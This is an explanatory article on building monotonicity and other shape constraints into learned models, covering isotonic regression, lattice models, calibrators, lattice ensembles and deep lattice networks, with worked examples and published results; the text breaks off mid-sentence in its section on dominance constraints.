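# Monotonicity and Shape Constraints Built into Learned Models

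## What is a shape constraint, and why not leave it to the data?

A shape constraint is a rule about how a function's output may change as its inputs change. The most common is monotonicity, which requires that the output never fall (or never rise) when a chosen input rises. A lender, for example, may want a credit score that does not drop because an applicant's income went up. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (Gupta, Cotter and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a used car, whose estimated value should not go up with the distance it has been driven. Other constraints concern curvature, such as requiring each extra unit of a resource to bring a smaller gain than the one before. Statisticians have fitted functions under such rules since the 1950s. Machine learning researchers adopted them because flexible models easily break them, even when nobody doubts that they hold.

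### Models and monotone functions

A model is a function $f(x;\theta)$, where the input $x=(x_1,\dots,x_d)$ is a list of $d$ numbers and the parameters $\theta$ are the numbers that training adjusts. Training looks for parameters that make the training loss small. This loss measures how far the outputs are from the known answers in the training examples, often as an average squared difference. A very flexible model can overfit, which means it also matches chance patterns in those examples and then does worse on new cases.

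A neural network is a model made of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed activation function $\sigma$ to the sum:

$$y=\sigma(w_1x_1+\dots+w_kx_k+b).$$

A common activation is ReLU, $\max(0,z)$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise linear, meaning that its graph consists of flat pieces that meet at creases. Its parameters are the weights and biases. Because a weight can be positive or negative, increasing an input can raise or lower the output, and the direction can differ from place to place.

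A function is monotone in input $i$ if raising $x_i$, while all other inputs stay fixed, never lowers the output. In symbols,

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_i+\delta,\dots,x_d)\;\ge\;f(x_1,\dots,x_i,\dots,x_d)\qquad\text{for every } x \text{ and every } \delta>0.$$

For a differentiable function, this means the slope $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is never negative, though the function can have flat stretches. If the function must never rise, we can reverse the inequality or give the model $-x_i$ instead of $x_i$. The usual case in practice is a partially monotone function, which follows the rule for some inputs and is unconstrained in the others. The rule requires an input with a meaningful order, so it doesn't apply directly to addresses, photos or voice signals, as Wang and Gupta (2020) point out in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*.

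A function that is monotone in every input respects the componentwise order. That is, if $x_j\le x'_j$ for every $j$, written $x\le x'$, then $f(x)\le f(x')$. This holds because we can get from $x$ to $x'$ by raising one input at a time, and no step lowers the output. The order is only partial, because it leaves many pairs unranked. *Survival Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2026) gives a medical example. If one patient has both a higher antigen level and a higher Gleason grade (a measure of how aggressive the tumour cells are) than another, that patient's prostate cancer should recur sooner. If each patient is higher on one of the two measures, the order does not rank them, and a monotone model may predict earlier recurrence for either one.

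Monotonicity restricts how a model's output responds when one input changes and all others stay fixed. It does not restrict averages over a population, so people with higher incomes can still receive lower scores on average if they also carry more debt. It also doesn't necessarily cover a change in one person's circumstances, which can alter several inputs at once. For example, if a credit model takes both income and the ratio of debt to income, a raise changes both. A model that is monotone in income but unconstrained in the ratio can then lower that person's score.

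### Two inputs and 19,064 examples

If higher grades go with passing an exam, we might expect a model trained on enough students to learn this without a constraint. Wang and Gupta tested this on a very easy problem. They used records of 27,234 American law students, 19,064 of them for training, to predict whether a student would pass the bar exam from two inputs, undergraduate grade point average (GPA) and law school admission test (LSAT) score. They asked what would happen if a school used the prediction to guide admissions or scholarships.

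Wang and Gupta's two-layer neural network gave some students a lower score for better results. At an LSAT score of 15, it rated a student with a GPA of 2.7 above one with a GPA of 3.5. At a GPA of 2.5, it rated a student with an LSAT score of 10 above one with a 15. Gradient boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, had the same fault. So did a much simpler additive model, which sums one curve per input: $f(x)=c_1(x_1)+c_2(x_2)$. Wang and Gupta then retrained the additive model with a constraint on each of the two inputs.

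| Model | Constraints | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Lower score for a better result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0 | 94.97% | 94.89% | Yes, for some students |
| Boosted trees | 0 | 95.04% | 94.80% | Yes, for some students |
| Additive model | 0 | 94.93% | 94.89% | Yes, for some GPAs |
| Additive model | 2 | 94.90% | 94.97% | Never |

The test set contained about 5,400 students, a fifth of the total, so the best model classified about nine more students correctly than the worst. Someone choosing between these models by test accuracy would have had no warning that three were objectionable.

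Part of the cause is overfitting. Students cluster in some ranges of GPA and LSAT score, and where examples are sparse, a flexible model can fit a handful of them too closely. More data would help with that, but Wang and Gupta also describe a cause that more data would not fix. If a large university gave every student a GPA of 2.7, its good students would raise the pass rate at exactly 2.7, and the dip just above that value would accurately reflect the data. An unconstrained model would reproduce the dip more faithfully as it got more records. In such a case, the constraint is a decision about how a score may affect a person, which can't be learned from data.

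The constraints did not reduce accuracy here, but that isn't guaranteed. In the same paper's experiment on credit card defaults, which used 24 inputs and six constraints, test accuracy fell from 82.02% without the constraints to 80.86% with them. Wang and Gupta attribute the drop to chance in the sample, because training accuracy hardly changed. They may be right, but a drop of more than a percentage point on roughly 6,000 test cases is fairly large for chance variation.

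### Isotonic regression, and where it stops working

Statisticians studied shape constraints well before machine learning used them. Samworth and Sen (2018), in *Special Issue on “Nonparametric Inference Under Shape Constraints”*, trace the work to a 1956 paper by Grenander on mortality, which estimated a probability density assuming only that it decreases. The method was attractive because it had no tuning parameters to choose. The corresponding method for fitting a curve to data is isotonic regression, which several people discovered independently. De Leeuw, Hornik and Mair (2009), in *Isotone Optimization in R*, recount that when Constance van Eeden defended a dissertation on it in Amsterdam in 1958, her supervisor remarked in his speech that an American professor, Brunk, had published just before her.

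With one input, let $y_1,\dots,y_n$ be the responses in order of increasing input. Isotonic regression finds the fitted values $z_1\le z_2\le\dots\le z_n$ that minimise $\sum_i (y_i-z_i)^2$. The standard method, pooling adjacent violators, is simple enough to do by hand. For example, four rising doses of a drug might produce the responses 3, 6, 4 and 2.

1. The step from 3 to 6 goes up, so leave it.
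2. The step from 6 to 4 goes down. Pool the two values and replace each by their mean: 3, 5, 5, 2.
3. The last value, 2, is below 5. Add it to the pool, whose mean is now (6 + 4 + 2)/3 = 4: 3, 4, 4, 4.
4. The sequence no longer falls anywhere, so stop.

The squared error is 4 + 0 + 4 = 8, and no other non-decreasing sequence has a smaller one. The procedure uses the mean of each pool because that is the single value with the smallest squared error for the pool. Computing time grows only in proportion to $n$. Between the measured doses, any non-decreasing curve through the fitted points will do, and the usual choice is a staircase, as Lim (2025) explains in the review *Isotonic and Convex Regression*. The procedure imposes the rule without testing it, so if the drug stops working at high doses, the fit will not show it.

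With several inputs, the fit must still satisfy $z_i\le z_j$ whenever $x_i\le x_j$ in the componentwise order, but such pairs become rare as inputs are added. If $d$ inputs vary continuously and independently, the chance that the order ranks two random points is $2^{1-d}$, which is one half for two inputs and 1 in 512 for ten. The chance is higher when inputs tend to rise together. If the order ranks no two training points, no constraint applies, and the best fit is $z_i=y_i$, which reproduces the noise in the data. Luss, Rosset and Shahar (2011), in *Efficient regularized isotonic regression with application to gene–gene interaction search*, developed a version of isotonic regression that stops early to limit this overfitting. But from around six to eight inputs, their isotonic models predicted no better than linear regression, even on simulated data that a linear model fitted badly.

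Data can be sparse even with only two inputs. To model baseball players' salaries, Fernandes (2026), in *Bivariate Isotonic Regression by Dynamic Programming*, sorted the players by runs and hits into a grid of 42 cells, and 17 of the cells were empty. Han, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Isotonic regression in general dimensions*, proved that with $n$ data points and $d$ inputs, the worst-case squared error shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$ when $d$ is at least two, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with $n^{-2/3}$ for one input. Halving the error at these rates takes about three times as much data with one input and 256 times as much with eight.

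Computing time used to be a second obstacle. Gupta and colleagues put the general running time at the order of $n^4$, but *Maximum Flow and Minimum-Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time* (Chen, Kyng and colleagues, 2022) has since given an algorithm whose running time is almost linear in the number of order constraints. The statistical obstacle remains, and no algorithm can remove it, because the class of all monotone functions of many inputs is too large. Han and colleagues note that an additive model gets back to the $n^{-2/3}$ rate, but only by ruling out interactions between inputs. A practical monotone model has to allow some interactions while still being more restricted than the class of all monotone functions.

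### Three strategies and what each one guarantees

Engineers who want a flexible model to be monotone can build the property in, encourage it during training, or check the finished model and repair it if necessary. People use the word "guarantee" for all three approaches, but it means something different for each.

One way to build in a shape constraint is to choose a form of model that is monotone for every permitted setting of its parameters. The constrained law school model works this way. Each of its curves runs in straight lines between 20 points, and the heights of those points are parameters. The heights must never decrease from left to right, and whenever a training update breaks this rule, the software moves them back to permitted values. A curve with such heights cannot fall, and neither can a sum of such curves. The guarantee covers every input that the function accepts, including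 regions with no training data, and every function that training could have produced. As Wang and Gupta observe, there is therefore no question of whether the property generalises to new data. The guarantee assumes only that the software computes the function in the design, up to rounding, and that the parameters are permitted ones when training ends. The drawback is a smaller family of functions. Lattices, which are interpolated look-up tables, and several neural network designs are attempts to keep that family large.

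**Encouraging it.** Here the designer leaves the model alone and adds a penalty to the training loss, for instance

$$\lambda\sum_{(x,x')}\max\bigl(0,\;f(x;\theta)-f(x';\theta)\bigr)^2,$$

where the sum runs over sampled pairs with $x\le x'$ and the number $\lambda$ sets how much violations matter. This works with any architecture, though *DIM* (2025) notes that it often takes careful tuning. Gupta and colleagues explain why it guarantees nothing away from the sampled pairs, and usually not even there. Squaring makes a tiny violation almost free, so training will accept one in return for a slightly better fit. What remains is a statistical claim about one trained model: on a sample of test pairs, violations were rare or absent. The claim carries over to new inputs only if they resemble the sample. Relabelling the training examples so that they obey the rule has a similar weakness, since a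 flexible model can still dip between examples that rise.

A designer can train an ordinary model and then try to prove that it is monotone. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, defines the task: given a network $N$, an input $i$ and a region $A$ described by linear inequalities, decide whether $N(x)\le N(x')$ for all $x$ and $x'$ in $A$ where $x'$ differs from $x$ only in having a larger value of input $i$. The result is either a proof or a pair of inputs that violates the rule. A proof gives as strong a guarantee as a built-in design, but it covers only the region $A$ and that one network, so the check must be repeated after retraining. The approach also assumes that the checker is sound and finishes in time. For ReLU networks the problem is co-NP-complete, which means that a violation is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can quickly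 prove the absence of violations for every network.

When the check fails, engineers can use the counterexamples to train the model further, or they can correct its outputs afterwards. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) lists the first approach, among others. If engineers correct the outputs, any guarantee applies to the network and its correction together, so someone who later uses the network alone has no guarantee.

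## How does a lattice model guarantee monotonicity?

A lattice model stores a function as a table of values on a regular grid and interpolates between them. The model is guaranteed to be monotone when neighbouring entries in the table are in the right order. Interpolating a table is an old technique. Readers once did it by hand with the sine tables in textbooks, and colour management software for printers does it with tables that have three or four inputs. Gupta and colleagues at Google used the technique to build monotone models with up to 16 inputs, and later designs can take many more.

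### Training the entries of a table

Engineers used to fill in these tables by fitting another model and copying its values at the grid points, which ignores the error that interpolation adds afterwards. In lattice regression, which Garcia and Gupta introduced in 2009, the grid values are the model's parameters, and training adjusts them until the interpolated outputs fit the examples.

The smallest useful case has two inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and one grid point at each corner of the resulting square. Let $\theta_{10}$ be the value stored where the first input is 1 and the second is 0, and name the other three corners in the same way. The model is then

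$$f(x_1,x_2)=\theta_{00}(1-x_1)(1-x_2)+\theta_{10}\,x_1(1-x_2)+\theta_{01}(1-x_1)x_2+\theta_{11}\,x_1x_2.$$

Each product of $x$ terms is the interpolation weight of one corner. The four weights are never negative and add up to 1, and a corner's weight grows as the input moves towards it. When the input is at a corner, that corner's weight is 1, so the output equals the value stored there.

With $d$ inputs there are $2^d$ corners. Each corner $v$ is a list of zeros and ones, and its weight is

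$$\phi_v(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{d}x_i^{v_i}(1-x_i)^{1-v_i}.$$

For each input, the exponents select the factor $x_i$ if the corner has a 1 there and $1-x_i$ if it has a 0. This is multilinear interpolation. If we collect the stored values in a list $\theta$ and the weights in a list $\phi(x)$, the model is $f(x)=\theta\cdot\phi(x)$, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The function can curve as $x$ changes, but it is linear in the parameters. Training with squared error is therefore a convex problem, so a table that no small change can improve is the best table overall.

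Suppose a lender scores applicants on income (the first input) and years at their current address (the second). The score must be monotone in income, and the second input is unconstrained. Training without constraints might produce this table:

| | Lowest income | Highest income |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest years at address | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Most years at address | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The slope of the score in income is

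$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}=(1-x_2)(0.5-0.1)+x_2(0.3-0.4)=0.4-0.5\,x_2,$$

which is negative whenever $x_2$ exceeds 0.8. At $x_2=0.9$, for example, raising income from 0.25 to 0.75 lowers the score from 0.3575 to 0.3325. If few applicants have lived that long at one address, test accuracy will hardly reveal the problem. In the table it is easy to see, because the bottom row falls from 0.4 to 0.3.

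### Why it is enough to compare neighbours

Gupta and colleagues proved that a lattice function is monotone in input $i$ exactly when, for every two neighbouring grid points that differ only in input $i$, the value at the higher point is at least the value at the lower one.

One direction of the proof holds because the function equals the stored values at the grid points. If a point's higher neighbour has a smaller value, moving up to that neighbour lowers the output, so the function is not monotonically increasing.

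For the other direction, group the corners into pairs $(v,v')$ that differ only in input $i$, with $v'$ the higher one. The weights of the two corners have every factor in common except the one for input $i$. If $\alpha_v$ is the product of the common factors, the pair contributes $\alpha_v\,[\theta_v(1-x_i)+\theta_{v'}x_i]$ to the output. Taking the slope and adding up the pairs gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=\sum_{(v,v')}\alpha_v\,(\theta_{v'}-\theta_v).$$

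The numbers $\alpha_v$ are never negative and add up to 1, so the slope at any point is a weighted average of the differences between neighbours. If no difference is negative, the average can't be negative. In the lender's table the two differences are 0.4 and −0.1, and the average turns negative once the second has enough weight. On a finer grid the same argument applies within each cell, and the function can't drop where cells meet because it is continuous there.

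We can repair the table by projection, which replaces it with the nearest table that obeys the rule, measured by the sum of squared changes. Only one pair is out of order, 0.4 and 0.3, and the projection replaces both values with their mean, 0.35, as isotonic regression does when it pools two responses. The slope in income becomes $0.4(1-x_2)$, which falls to zero at the top of the range of $x_2$ but is never negative. The score can still rise or fall with the second input. More years at an address raise it from 0.1 to 0.35 at the lowest income and reduce it from 0.5 to 0.35 at the highest.

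The lemma also shows that the constraints are no stricter than necessary, because every monotone function that the lattice can represent satisfies them. When the same functions are written in other ways, the constraints used to make them monotone can be too strict. The repaired model, for example, multiplies out to the polynomial $0.1+0.4x_1+0.25x_2-0.4x_1x_2$. A common way to make a polynomial monotone is to forbid negative coefficients, which would exclude this model even though it is monotone in income. Other shapes can also be written as linear inequalities on grid values. For instance, *Global Optimization Networks* (Zhao, Louidor and colleagues, 2022) derives the inequalities that give a lattice a single peak.

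### Half a million inequalities

The method's main drawback is the size of the table. For each constrained input, the $2^d$ corners form $2^{d-1}$ pairs, and each pair needs an inequality. If all inputs are constrained, there are $d\cdot2^{d-1}$ inequalities.

| Inputs | Grid values | Inequalities if all inputs are constrained |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 524,288 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 10,485,760 |

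Gupta and colleagues put the practical limit at not much more than 20 inputs. A grid with three points per input instead of two reaches that limit with fewer inputs, because 12 inputs need 531,441 values.

Training usually uses stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the loss on one or a few examples. Any step can put neighbouring values out of order. In principle one could project the table after every step, but when a grid point belongs to many pairs, repairing one pair can break another, and Gupta and colleagues found a full projection each time impractical. Their alternative keeps the values in order throughout the step. It follows the step until two neighbours become equal, then continues only with the part of the step that doesn't push them past each other, and so on until the step is used up or no movement is possible. For example,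 if the bottom row of the lender's table stood at 0.34 and 0.36, and a step would take it to 0.40 and 0.30, the two values would meet at 0.35 and stay there.

With a single pair this gives the same answer as the exact projection. With many pairs it can get stuck, because once it makes two values equal, it keeps them equal for the rest of the step. Later steps usually let the values differ again, and Gupta and colleagues measured about the same accuracy as with more exact methods. The approximation can worsen the fit, but monotonicity is still guaranteed because the table satisfies every inequality throughout training. Gupta and colleagues also tried LightTouch, which penalises a random selection of constraints at each step and does one full projection at the end, so a model saved halfway through training may still violate the constraints.

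Gupta and colleagues report that training is generally 10 to 1,000 times faster without the monotonicity constraints, depending on how strongly the data conflict with them. Splitting the data among 100 machines and averaging the resulting tables speeds up constrained training, and the average of several monotone lattices is still monotone. But averaging moves the values away from the limits set by the constraints, where the best fit often lies, and the averaged models needed more data to reach the same accuracy.

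Evaluating a trained model can also be slow, because multilinear interpolation uses every corner. Simplex interpolation uses only $d+1$ of them. It starts at the all-zeros corner and changes one coordinate at a time from 0 to 1, in order from the largest input to the smallest, until it reaches the all-ones corner. For the input (0.8, 0.2, 0.3), it uses corners 000, 100, 101 and 111. Their weights are 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, the gaps between successive values in the sequence 1, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2, 0. With 20 inputs, one evaluation took 750 nanoseconds, compared with about 12 milliseconds for multilinear interpolation.

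The same inequalities guarantee monotonicity with either interpolation method. Simplex interpolation divides the cube into regions in which the function is linear, and in each region the slope along an input is the difference between the values at two neighbouring corners. If those values are out of order, monotonicity fails over a larger area than with the other method. With the lender's original table, the score would fall as income rises throughout the half of the square where $x_1$ is less than $x_2$.

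### Calibrators

With only two grid points per input, a multilinear function is a straight line along any one input when the others are fixed. Real effects are rarely linear. For example, an extra kilometre matters more between two nearby addresses than between two distant ones. Gupta and colleagues therefore pass each input through a calibrator before it enters the lattice. A calibrator is a curve made of straight pieces, like those in the constrained law school model, and training sets its heights at the same time as the grid values. In a model that matched business listings, the learned calibrator for distance resembled a logarithm.

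If the heights never decrease, the calibrator is monotone, and so is the combined model. Raising income can't lower calibrated income, and raising calibrated income can't lower the lattice's output. However, training is no longer convex, so it may end at a solution that isn't the best one. Gupta and colleagues still found good solutions from a single starting point.

Calibrators greatly reduce the number of parameters a model needs. For a model that scored how well an advertisement matches a search query, cross-validation chose a grid of two points for each of the five inputs, and the model had 57 parameters in total. Without calibrators, cross-validation chose four points per input, which required 1,024 parameters. Test accuracy was 78.7% with calibrators and 78.4% without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

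Categories and missing values need separate treatment because they have no natural place in the order. For a category such as a country, the calibrator learns a number for each one. A missing value can also get a learned number, or its own layer of grid points. Engineers can add inequalities that keep the score for a missing value between the scores for the lowest and highest possible values. Even with these inequalities, a monotonic model can give an applicant with a very low income a better score for leaving the field blank.

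### Many small lattices instead of one

Calibrators make a coarse grid good enough, but they don't change the exponential growth in the number of corners. In 2016 Canini, Cotter and colleagues, in *Fast and Flexible Monotonic Functions with Ensembles of Lattices*, avoided it by adding up many lattices that each see only a few inputs:

$$F(x)=\alpha_0+\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\alpha_\ell\,f_\ell(x_{s_\ell}),$$

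where $x_{s_\ell}$ is the subset of inputs that goes into lattice $\ell$. If each lattice has $s$ inputs, the table entries number $L\cdot2^s$. On a matching problem with 54 inputs, 9 of them constrained, the best ensemble had 350 lattices with six inputs each, or 22,400 grid values. A single lattice would have needed about 18 quadrillion.

The sum is monotone in an input if every lattice is monotone in it and no weight $\alpha_\ell$ is negative. This condition is stricter than necessary, unlike the one in the lemma for a single lattice. For example, it rules out an ensemble in which one lattice falls by 0.1 wherever another rises by 0.2, even though their sum would still rise. The ensemble is also less flexible because inputs can interact only if they share a lattice. It can therefore represent more functions than an additive model, but not every monotone function.

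Canini and colleagues' algorithm, Crystals, chooses which inputs should share a lattice. It first trains a small lattice on every pair of inputs and measures its twist, which is how much the slopes on its two parallel sides differ. In the lender's original table, the slopes in income are 0.4 and −0.1, so income and years at an address interact strongly. If the slopes were equal, the two inputs would not interact, and a sum of lattices could represent their effects without putting them in the same lattice. Crystals then groups the inputs so that pairs with a large twist end up in the same lattice.

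On the problem with 54 inputs, these ensembles were 0.25 to 0.3 percentage points more accurate than random forests, which average many decision trees, and ran about ten times faster. Canini and colleagues also proved that an ensemble whose lattices share one set of calibrators is equivalent to a single large lattice. When there are few enough inputs, merging the lattices can reduce the number of stored values. In one model with 14 inputs, 300 lattices held 153,600 values in total, while the equivalent single lattice held 16,384.

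### Stacking lattices in layers

You, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions*, went further and stacked lattices in layers, as in a neural network. Their networks alternate three kinds of layer:

- Calibrators rescale each number separately. They clip values outside their range, so the output goes flat there instead of falling.
- Linear embeddings form weighted sums, which lets training decide what combination of inputs each lattice receives. The weights on monotone inputs can't be negative.
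- Ensembles of small lattices model the interactions.

A network with several layers keeps the guarantee by treating any value that depends on a constrained input as monotone and requiring every later layer to be non-decreasing in it. The network keeps values that depend only on unconstrained inputs separate until they enter a lattice. When one constrained input rises, no monotone value in the first layer falls, and the other values don't change. None of the second layer's monotone outputs can then fall, and the same argument applies to each later layer up to the final output. The unconstrained inputs can still push the output either way, because a lattice's parameters don't have to be ordered along them.

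Seungil You and colleagues project the parameters after each training step. They set negative weights in the linear layers to zero and apply the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm to each calibrator. For the lattices, they use an iterative method that stops at a tolerance of $10^{-7}$, so neighbouring values may be very slightly out of order.

Stacking lattices is only useful with something between them. You and colleagues proved that if multilinear lattices feed directly into one another, each with its own separate inputs, the result is one larger multilinear lattice. This result does not extend to simplex interpolation. A simplex lattice that stores 1 at the all-ones corner and 0 everywhere else outputs the smallest of its inputs. For inputs (0.8, 0.2, 0.3), the weight on that corner is 0.2, so the lattice outputs 0.2. Another choice of values gives the largest input. Earlier work had shown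 that non-negative weighted sums combined with minima and maxima can approximate any partially monotone function on a bounded domain as closely as desired, so deep lattice networks can too. However, the proof covers networks with simplex interpolation, and the ones that You and colleagues tested all used multilinear interpolation.

In those tests, the extra depth improved accuracy only slightly. On three classification tasks, deep lattice networks beat Crystals by 0.13 to 0.47 percentage points but used about 2 to 12 times as many parameters. The smallest gain was about ten more correct classifications out of 7,919 test examples. On a fourth task, predicting ratings, the error fell from 1.2109 to 1.2096 with 41 times as many parameters. If a small ensemble is already adequate, these results give little reason to replace it.

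### Google's case studies

The case for lattices rested at first on Google's own products. Gupta and colleagues ran three classification experiments in which the engineers responsible for the product had asked for monotonicity:

| | Business matching | Ad-query scoring | Rendering classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs (constrained) | 9 (7) | 5 (5) | 16 (15) |
| Training examples | 8,000 | 235,996 | 20,000 |
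| Test examples | 4,000 | 58,224 | 2,500 |
| Grid values | 1,728 | 32 | 65,536 |
| Linear model | 66.6% | 77.2% | 54.6% |
| Random forest | 81.2% | 78.8% | 61.3% |
| Monotone lattice | 81.9% | 78.7% | 63.0% |

The business matching model decided whether two listings described the same business, given measures such as how similar their names and streets were. The linear model did badly because the inputs interact. Two pizza places at one address may be different businesses if one replaced the other, and two Starbucks cafes can face each other across a street. Removing the monotonicity constraints reduced the lattice's accuracy from 81.9% to 81.4%, a difference of about 20 of the 4,000 test pairs, which Gupta and colleagues found statistically significant. But they tuned the model's other settings with the constraints in place and did not retune them after removing the constraints, which gives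 the constrained version an advantage.

The rendering classifier decided whether to show an element on a web page. Its table had more than three values per training example, which would normally risk severe overfitting, yet it beat the random forest by 1.7 percentage points. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the constraints, which restrict the values that few or no examples determine. This is plausible but untested here, because they did not report results for the same lattice without constraints. Training took about five hours, most of it spent keeping the values in order.

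A fourth experiment, with data from YouTube, better shows what accuracy figures can miss. The model ranked videos to watch next from 12 inputs, all constrained, and learned from up to 400 million pairs of videos. In each pair, a user had clicked one of the videos. In half of the pairs, the other video was the suggestion just above it, which the user had passed over. In the other half, it was a video that the existing system had ranked ten places lower, chosen to keep the new ranking close to the old one. On held-out clicks, the unconstrained lattice was about half a percentage point more accurate. In live tests, however, the monotone model did better on measures of user engagement, for which Gupta and colleagues give no figures. They explain that users can only click on videos that the existing system had already ranked highly, and that the unconstrained model bent the function in regions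 with few clicks to gain accuracy where clicks were dense. A live system has to rank all videos, including those in the sparse regions.

Canini and colleagues found a similar pattern in a later task about showing page elements. On test examples sampled the same way as the training data, which were mostly difficult cases, their constrained ensemble and a random forest both scored about 75%. On a more realistic sample from more countries, the ensemble scored 91.15% and the forest 90.51%. Both results suggest that constraints help most where the training data are thin or unrepresentative. Most of this evidence comes from the company that developed the method and is based on data that outsiders can't obtain.

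### Lattices in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently used lattices for forecasts that come with probabilities. A 90% quantile is a value that the outcome should stay below 90% of the time, so it must never be lower than the 80% quantile. Models that estimate quantiles often break this rule. Narayan, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Strategies for Quantile Regression*, give the example of a customer who hears that a delivery has a 90% chance of arriving within 38 minutes and an 80% chance of arriving within 40. They prevent this by making the quantile level an extra input and constraining a deep lattice network to be monotone in it. On four simulated problems, ordinary neural networks had violation rates between 0.3% and 38%, while the constrained lattices had no violations.

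*Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (Erdmann, Bentsen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to solar power, forecasting sunlight at a weather station in Norway for the next 36 hours from the previous four days of measurements. Each hour has 246 inputs, far too many for lattices alone, so an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences, first condenses the data into a shorter list of numbers. Small lattices then combine these numbers with the quantile level, which enters every lattice as a monotone input.

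When Erdmann and colleagues replaced the lattices with an ordinary network, its quantiles crossed in about 3% of cases. The lattice version can't produce a crossing, and its average error was about the same (43.3 against 42.6, within the variation between training runs). The lattice version's prediction intervals were somewhat more reliable, but it was slow, taking more than two seconds per forward pass on a laptop. The guarantee covers only the quantile level. The LSTM is unconstrained, so the forecast can respond to cloud cover or any other measurement in either direction. This design makes lattices usable with large inputs, as long as the guarantee is needed only for an input that can bypass the unconstrained part.

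Google's open-source library, TensorFlow Lattice, still works but shows little sign of active development. Its latest version, 2.1.1 from July 2024, contains only bug fixes, according to TensorFlow's *Releases*. Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, recorded no new code between that release and October 2025, although Google had not archived the project. Anaconda's *tensorflow-lattice* page still listed 2.1.1 as the newest version in May 2026. The library is still in use. Ecosyste.ms' *tensorflow-lattice* page counted about 78,500 downloads in one month in spring 2025, though such counts usually include automated installations. Since March 2024 the library has depended on a separate package, tf_keras, because newer versions of TensorFlow switched to an interface the library doesn't support. A team that adopts it now should expect to do some maintenance itself. Erdmann and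 colleagues instead used PyTorch Lattice, which implements the same techniques for PyTorch.

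## Which other shapes can be built in?

Monotonicity fixes only the direction of an effect, but people often know more than that. They may know that the effect tapers off, that it depends on how reliable a measurement is, or that the best value lies somewhere in the middle. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers at Google expressed several such rules as linear inequalities on lattice values, so that the methods for training monotone lattices could enforce them too. A separate neural network design enforces convexity. Some of these shapes are not preserved when a model gets another layer, which limits the guarantees available for deep models.

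### Diminishing returns

A renter may much prefer 60 square metres to 50 but care less about the step from 90 to 100. Gupta, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Diminishing Returns Shape Constraints for Interpretability and Regularization*, use this example to introduce models that are increasing and concave in an input. Concave means that the slope never increases:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\ge 0,\qquad \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}\le 0.$$

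A convex function has a slope that never decreases. A decreasing convex function has diminishing returns. For example, each extra cashier in a shop shortens the wait by less than the one before.

A lattice with two grid points per input is a straight line along any one input, so the bend has to come from the calibrator. If the calibrator has heights $\beta_k$ at positions $\nu_k$, it is concave when

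$$\frac{\beta_k-\beta_{k-1}}{\nu_k-\nu_{k-1}}\;\ge\;\frac{\beta_{k+1}-\beta_k}{\nu_{k+1}-\nu_k}\qquad\text{for every } k.$$

The positions stay fixed during training, so this is a linear inequality on three heights. The lattice must also be increasing in that input, because a falling lattice would turn the curve upside down. With three grid points per input, neighbouring lattice values must satisfy the same condition: $\theta_1-\theta_0\ge\theta_2-\theta_1$.

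The guarantee does not hold at the bottom of the input's range. The software clips values below that point, so the function is flat below it and the slope increases where the function starts to climb.

These inequalities also apply to one input at a time. Suppose a model predicts the success of a party from the number of guests, $x_1$, and the number of bottles of wine, $x_2$. The function $x_1x_2$ is a straight line in either input when the other is fixed, which counts as concave. But when both inputs equal $x$, the function becomes $x^2$, whose slope increases. Joint concavity rules this out by requiring concavity in every direction. Gupta and colleagues found it harder to judge when that stronger rule is justified in real problems.

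### Complements and trust

An average rating is better evidence when it is based on many reviews. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Shape Constraints for Set Functions*, turned this idea into the Edgeworth constraint, named after a nineteenth-century economist who studied goods that make each other more valuable. For a smooth function, the constraint is $\partial^2 f/\partial x_1\partial x_2\ge 0$. On a lattice with two inputs and two grid points for each, it becomes

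$$f(1,1)-f(0,1)\;\ge\;f(1,0)-f(0,0).$$

The left side is the effect of raising the first input when the second is high, and the right side is the same effect when the second is low. A model that scores restaurants might have this table:

| | Lowest rating | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Few reviews | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Many reviews | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Going from the lowest rating to the highest adds 0.4 to the score with many reviews and 0.2 with few, so the constraint holds. Between those two review counts, the slope in rating is $0.2+0.2x_2$, which rises steadily with the number of reviews. With $d$ inputs, there is one such inequality for each combination of the other inputs' grid points, or $2^{d-2}$ in all. Cotter and colleagues proved that these conditions are necessary and sufficient. The reversed inequality describes substitutes, such as subscriptions to two video services, where having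 one reduces the value of the other.

The restaurant table still has a fault. At the lowest rating, a restaurant scores 0.5 with many reviews and 0.4 with few, although many bad reviews are stronger evidence against it. Cotter and colleagues' trapezoid constraint prevents this by requiring the range of possible outputs to widen, or at least not shrink, as the measurement becomes more trustworthy:

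$$f(0,1)\le f(0,0)\qquad\text{and}\qquad f(1,1)\ge f(1,0).$$

The model must also be monotone in the rating. Changing the 0.5 to 0.3 would satisfy all these requirements. Subtracting the first inequality from the second gives the Edgeworth constraint, so on this grid the trapezoid constraint is stricter. On finer grids neither implies the other, according to TensorFlow's documentation for *tfl.layers.Lattice*, because the trapezoid constraint applies only at the lowest and highest ratings.

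### Dominance

In a sales forecast, last week's sales should usually count for more than sales from ten weeks ago. Gupta, Louidor and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional Shape Constraints*, define monotonic dominance of input $a$ over input $b$ as

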